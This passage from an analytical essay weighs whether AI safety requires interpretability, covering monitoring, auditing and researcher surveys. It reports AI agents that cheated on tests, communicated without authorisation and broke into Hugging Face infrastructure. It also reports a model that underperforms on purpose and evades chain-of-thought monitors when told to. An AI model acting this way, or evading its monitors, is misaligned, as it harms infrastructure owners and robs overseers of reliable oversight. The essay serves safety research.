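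OpenAI explained the models' behaviour by looking at what training had rewarded. Its review found that during the training that produced the internal model, cheating became more common and unauthorised communication between agents became more serious. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Impossible tasks also played a large part. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This explanation identifies things OpenAI can change, such as broken tasks and badly designed rewards, without identifying anything inside the network.

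Containing the models didn't require understanding their internal mechanisms either. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the evaluations, cut off network access, shut down the models and restricted access to their parameters. But the attack was already over. Most of the agents had stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face had shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI didn't learn until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

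OpenAI had missed several chances to act sooner. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board in May. In June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the same evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the weakness they had used and restarted the tests two days before the attack began to take shape, on 7 July. Wiener's warning about an operator with a switch but no timely information fits this case, but the problem was not that the information was hidden in the activations. OpenAI already had much of what it needed, but the people in charge didn't realise what it meant.

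OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also ran the models in the setup it uses for customers, with instructions to stay within bounds, and found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. These are strong arguments for controls outside the model, although OpenAI made both estimates itself, after it knew what to look for, and called some of the experiments preliminary.

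METR could not assess whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how best to remove the tendency. Knowing what produced the tendency inside the model might have helped answer both questions. The logs and reasoning show how the agents behaved in this situation, but to predict their behaviour in a very different one, OpenAI would need either further tests or that knowledge of the model's internals.

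### GPT-6 Astra and the loss of written evidence

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised much more computing power for its chain-of-thought monitoring. On 3 September, eight days after METR published its report, OpenAI released a model whose chain of thought is less informative.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, so the company thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

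Forkast, a trade news site, reports that control, measured by how far a model can shape its reasoning as instructed, rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. It also reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, which OpenAI's overview doesn't mention. A network with recurrent depth generally sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. With four passes through 50 layers, it can take about 200 steps between written tokens instead of 50. That would weaken one of Korbak and colleagues' reasons for expecting long reasoning to appear in the text.

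OpenAI presents other evidence that Astra is safer than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor catches as well as how much occurs, so it can't show by itself how much safer Astra is. If Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80%, Sol gets 80 flags. Astra could get 40 flags by misbehaving 50 times at the same detection rate, or by misbehaving 100 times with the monitor catching only 40%. Weaker monitoring probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because OpenAI found the evasion mainly when it told Astra to evade, and other tests also showed Astra respecting its limits better.

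OpenAI released Astra despite the decline in monitorability. It now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power, and Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. The overview reports no measurements of Astra's activations, but it concludes that the results show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

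Reading a model's activations is an obvious way to try to detect underperformance, and Anthropic's system cards show that a developer can routinely read them as part of an assessment. But in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing games, the examiners failed to detect underperformance even though they could read the activations.

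## What researchers judge to be necessary

Researchers disagree about whether auditors who look beyond a model's chain of thought have to explain how the model works, and about whether a company should release a very capable model without such an explanation. Their opinions are weaker evidence than experiments. They have mostly read the same studies, so ten who agree may only be repeating one result, and some have built careers or companies on a particular answer. But nobody can experiment on systems that don't exist yet, so informed opinion is a large part of the evidence about them.

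### What the surveys asked

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 912 researchers estimated how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to learn a system's "true reasons" for a particular choice. Under the survey's definition, a system gives its true reasons if it correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand, even if the decision itself is wrong. The median answer was "unlikely" (a probability of 10 to 40%). Only 20% of the researchers gave better than even odds.

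A related question was whether people could trust at least some leading systems in 2043 to explain their actions accurately, and the median answer was a 50% chance. Fifteen more years of progress may not explain the whole difference, because this question required only some systems to meet the standard, not typical ones. In the same round, the researchers gave 2047 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey. So they don't seem to have expected trustworthy explanations long before machines that outperform people at everything.

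These answers are forecasts, so they don't show whether safety requires explanations. A researcher who answered "unlikely" might find that alarming, or might consider it no worse than taking aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. The 2028 question was also about the explanations a system gives its users, so the correct answer would be no if users couldn't learn a model's reasons, even if its engineers could find its faults with a probe.

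For the latest round, held in December 2024, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses were usable. Portfolio reports that the sample probably contains too few people from the most advanced AI companies, which publish less and less at the surveyed venues. Those people have the best access to the internals of the most capable models. The results also depend heavily on wording. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2042, but they gave the same chance to the automation of every occupation only by 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. If a survey asked whether "understanding" is "necessary" for "safety", respondents could interpret at least those three words differently.

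### Whether outward behaviour can reveal deceit

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known recent case for examining the internals of AI systems in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He expected these systems to become so central to the economy and national security, and so autonomous, that he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

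Amodei's argument depends on the premise, stated in a footnote, that a deceitful model would lie to developers who look for deceit by talking to it. He compares such questioning to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, where the answer may be informative but isn't reliable. He adds that opacity prolongs the dispute about AI risk, because researchers can't observe a model thinking deceitful thoughts.

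Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to find this argument convincing. He explained why he changed his mind in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025). His opinion carries some extra weight because it goes against the interests of his own field.

Nanda accepts that a sophisticated deceiver could behave perfectly in tests. But he doesn't think this shows that researchers must look inside the model, because methods for doing so don't reliably rule out deception either. The tools for reading a model's internal states introduce errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. And to certify that a model contains no deception, researchers would have to show that they hadn't missed any.

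One reader commented on the post that researchers could get around this problem if they understood 99.9% of a model. They could then run only that part and discard the rest, which might contain a deceptive mechanism. Another reader replied that existing explanations account for more like 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of a model they address.

Nanda wants developers to combine many imperfect methods. Besides interpretability, he suggests setting traps, questioning many copies of a model that can't coordinate their answers, and editing a model's chain of thought so that it seems to have concluded that it isn't being tested. He values interpretability partly because it may fail in different cases than the other methods do.

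The value of combining methods depends almost entirely on whether they fail independently. Suppose three methods each miss one deceptive model in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss the same model only once in a thousand (0.1³), which is about the reliability that Nanda says he might call high. But if half of each method's misses come from models clever enough to evade all three, the combination misses at least one in twenty. That is fifty times as many, and the methods' individual success rates of 90% don't show which case applies.

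This disagreement is about facts, so experiments can address it. So far the results support Nanda's view more than the claim that only inside methods can work. Black-box tools did best in both audits that compared methods tool by tool, and neither inside nor outside methods reliably caught deliberate underperformance. But one reader of Nanda's post gave a good reason not to extend such results to commercial products. Companies train their products to sound friendly much more heavily than researchers train their experimental models to, so a product's words may reveal less about it, while its activations may still reveal as much.

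Events since 2025 have supported both sides. Nanda had said that chain-of-thought monitoring was probably an easier gain than interpretability. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about tricking the scorer, so METR could catch them just by reading their text. But another of Nanda's readers had predicted that the models most in need of monitoring might reason in a form people can't read. Sixteen months after Nanda's claim, OpenAI released Astra, whose chain of thought is less informative than its predecessor's.

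### Whether anyone can explain a large network

Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably detect a wide range of problems in a model, such as tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, and that Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He based this on recent progress. Researchers had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized Claude model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case they had found about 3%. They had also traced how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" activates one for Austin.

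Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability will probably fail in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They regard a large network as a complex system, in which a huge number of weak connections produce behaviour that the individual parts don't show. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. People often can't explain their own choices either, such as why they picked one parking space over the next.

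Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind would leave out something important about an advanced model. The model's parameters fill terabytes, while the explanation may fill less than a kilobyte, a compression of more than a billion to one. If anyone could compress a model that far without losing anything important, they say, developers could have built a far smaller one in the first place.

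This is a strong argument against explaining everything a model does, but an operator may need to know only one thing about it. The explanation that ALVINN steered by the grass leaves out almost everything about the network, yet it was enough to predict that ALVINN would have trouble at bridges.

The argument is harder to answer when the operator needs to know that something never happens. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a short explanation keeps the general pattern but loses the exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. If an explanation correctly predicts a model's behaviour in 99% of cases, and the model is dangerous in one case in 10,000, all the dangerous cases could be among the 1% that the explanation gets wrong.

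They then turn to the field's record, which they describe as more than a decade of excitement with almost no practical return:

- In 2021, researchers found a unit in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. On a different dataset, the same unit responded most strongly to other kinds.
- In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task. When the researchers slightly changed the format of the task, those components explained less of the model's performance.
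- DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. They had detected harmful intent in users' messages less well than a simple baseline.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the failure of methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Some of these methods gave nearly the same picture after researchers had randomised layers of the network. This is weaker evidence against mechanistic interpretability than they suggest because, as Barez and colleagues explain, such methods were never designed to reveal a network's computation.

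Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to work from the top down instead, with a method called representation engineering. Researchers using it look for patterns across many units that correspond to something like honesty, and use those patterns to steer the model. They say it has made models more honest and harder to attack. Hendrycks helped to develop the method, so he has a stake here, as Amodei does. Their warning about exceptions also applies to this method, because a single direction that stands for honesty drastically simplifies a network. Erramilli's probe, which reads a direction of this kind, lost most of its usefulness on unfamiliar requests.

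Nanda's own team has since moved partway towards their position. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that his team was giving up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models. It now prefers work that it can test on current models, using measurable tasks connected to a specific safety goal. One of his examples was Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summed up Nanda's view by saying that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead".

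Nanda still thinks the field deserves investment, while Hendrycks and Hiscott would reduce that investment and plan on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability will fail. Their disagreement with Amodei is partly about forecasts. The auditing results give little reason to think that Anthropic will reach its 2027 goal. But the J-lens, which came out a year after both essays, led to a new way of training models, so "almost no return" is no longer quite fair.

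### What only an explanation could provide

Barez and colleagues try to specify when mechanistic analysis becomes necessary. They name four purposes for which researchers need it most:

- finding intentions that a model's outputs hide
- understanding how a model produces a behaviour
- verifying that a model lacks a capability, since a behavioural test can only show that it has one
- giving safety guarantees that hold beyond the inputs tested

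Explaining how a behaviour arises requires mechanistic analysis almost by definition. For other purposes, engineers sometimes have alternatives. Drexler's argument lets them conclude that a component can't reveal a password it never received. Reluplex proved properties of collision-avoidance networks for inputs nobody had tried, using the networks' weights without an explanation of how they worked. A simple probe detected the sleeper agents' backdoor. Each of these methods works only under narrow conditions, so Barez and colleagues may well be right that only mechanistic analysis would be enough for a general-purpose model with a hidden intention.

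Mechanistic analysis can't yet rule out deception in a model. Researchers often study a more readable stand-in for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder. Barez and colleagues warn that even if the stand-in contains no mechanism for deception, the original model may still have one, because two systems can produce the same outputs with different algorithms. They distrust behavioural tests for the same reason.

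These researchers don't insist that people would still need mechanistic understanding if someone could guarantee a system's safety without it. Better training might prevent the failures that researchers now have to look inside a system to find, though the field hasn't agreed on whether that will happen. For the near future, they expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable, because developers can use it to diagnose failures that tests miss and to design better training.

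Elsewhere in the survey, Barez and colleagues write that the link many studies assume between understanding and safety is "largely untested". This is hard to reconcile with calling the analysis indispensable, though it may turn out to be; nobody can know yet. Even a perfect explanation would solve only part of the problem, because an engineer who knows exactly how a model refuses requests still has to decide which ones it should refuse.

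### What counts as understanding

Some of these disagreements are mainly about what "understand" means. Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the demand for a detailed explanation of a model's mechanisms, but their approach, representation engineering, still requires access to the model's activations and the ability to read properties from them. They point out that an MRI scanner shows blood flow in the brain but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron, so Amodei's comparison with an MRI suits their approach better than his. A scan that detected lying would satisfy much of what Amodei asks for, even if nobody could explain how the model lies.

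Amodei hopes for more than that, including maps of a model's circuits, but he also says that interpretability is not all-or-nothing. He calls total ignorance unacceptable, and Hendrycks, Hiscott and Nanda don't defend it.

People who want a full explanation may disagree about when they have one. Barez and colleagues note that a label such as "borzoi detector" is partly a researcher's choice, and that several descriptions of a mechanism can fit the same experiments. Suppose one engineer says that ALVINN steers by grass, and another says that it steers by any large patch in the upper corner of the image. Both are right on the training road, but they would expect different steering on a road with a long blue wall in place of the grass. An operator can choose between the explanations by testing their predictions on new cases. If the predictions never differ in any case that matters, the choice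 doesn't affect safety.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field needs philosophers' continuing help to clarify its concepts and refine its methods. Philosophers have worked on similar problems in other sciences. Clearer terms would help with claims such as "we understand 99.9% of the model". The figure could refer to the model's parameters, its behaviour on ordinary text, or the behaviour that matters for safety, and the share understood could be very different for each.

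### How much risk to accept

People who agree on the facts and terms may still disagree about what to do. David Weinberger, a philosopher and writer on technology, argued in Wired in 2018 against making AI "artificially stupid" for the sake of transparency. He thought demanding explanations could force designers to use simpler, less accurate systems. He proposed that society decide publicly what a system should achieve, such as fewer road deaths, and regulate it by whether it does. An unexplained crash would then matter less than the total number of crashes.

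Weinberger's proposal depends on regulators being able to measure the outcomes they care about and correct a system that falls short. This works for driverless cars, as Waymo's record shows, but much less well for rare disasters. Suppose a system saves 10,000 lives a year but has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 100 million people. On average it would kill 100,000 people a year, ten times as many as it saves. Yet it has a 99% chance of causing no disaster in its first decade, so regulators who judged it only by outcomes would almost certainly approve of it.

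Researchers differ widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 survey, 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. About a quarter saw at least a 25% chance. These are guesses about something unprecedented, and they don't show how much the danger would fall if interpretability improved. But someone who believes the chance is 25% can reasonably demand far stronger evidence before a release than someone who believes it is negligible.

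Barez and colleagues describe a "complete understanding" trap, in which developers hold back useful systems while they wait for an explanation that may never come. The public then goes without the benefits of those systems, and researchers can't learn from seeing them in use. Barez and colleagues would generally let developers release a system that meets rigorously defined thresholds, with exceptions for cases such as high-stakes uses. They also want investors to compare interpretability with other ways of spending the same money on safety.

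Even Amodei did not ask governments to require companies to examine a model's internal states before release. He wrote that the methods were too immature for it to be clear what such a law should require. He wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. He also wanted export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, so that they could use some of that time to make interpretability work before building the most powerful systems. His position is compatible with releasing today's models, as Anthropic continues to do, but implies that at some level of capability a developer should wait.

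Nanda is less hopeful that waiting for better interpretability would be enough. He doubts that people can build reliable safeguards against a system far more intelligent than they are, whatever methods they use. He thinks they can choose not to create such a system, rely on less powerful AI to find better methods first, or release it without fully reliable safeguards and "roll the dice".
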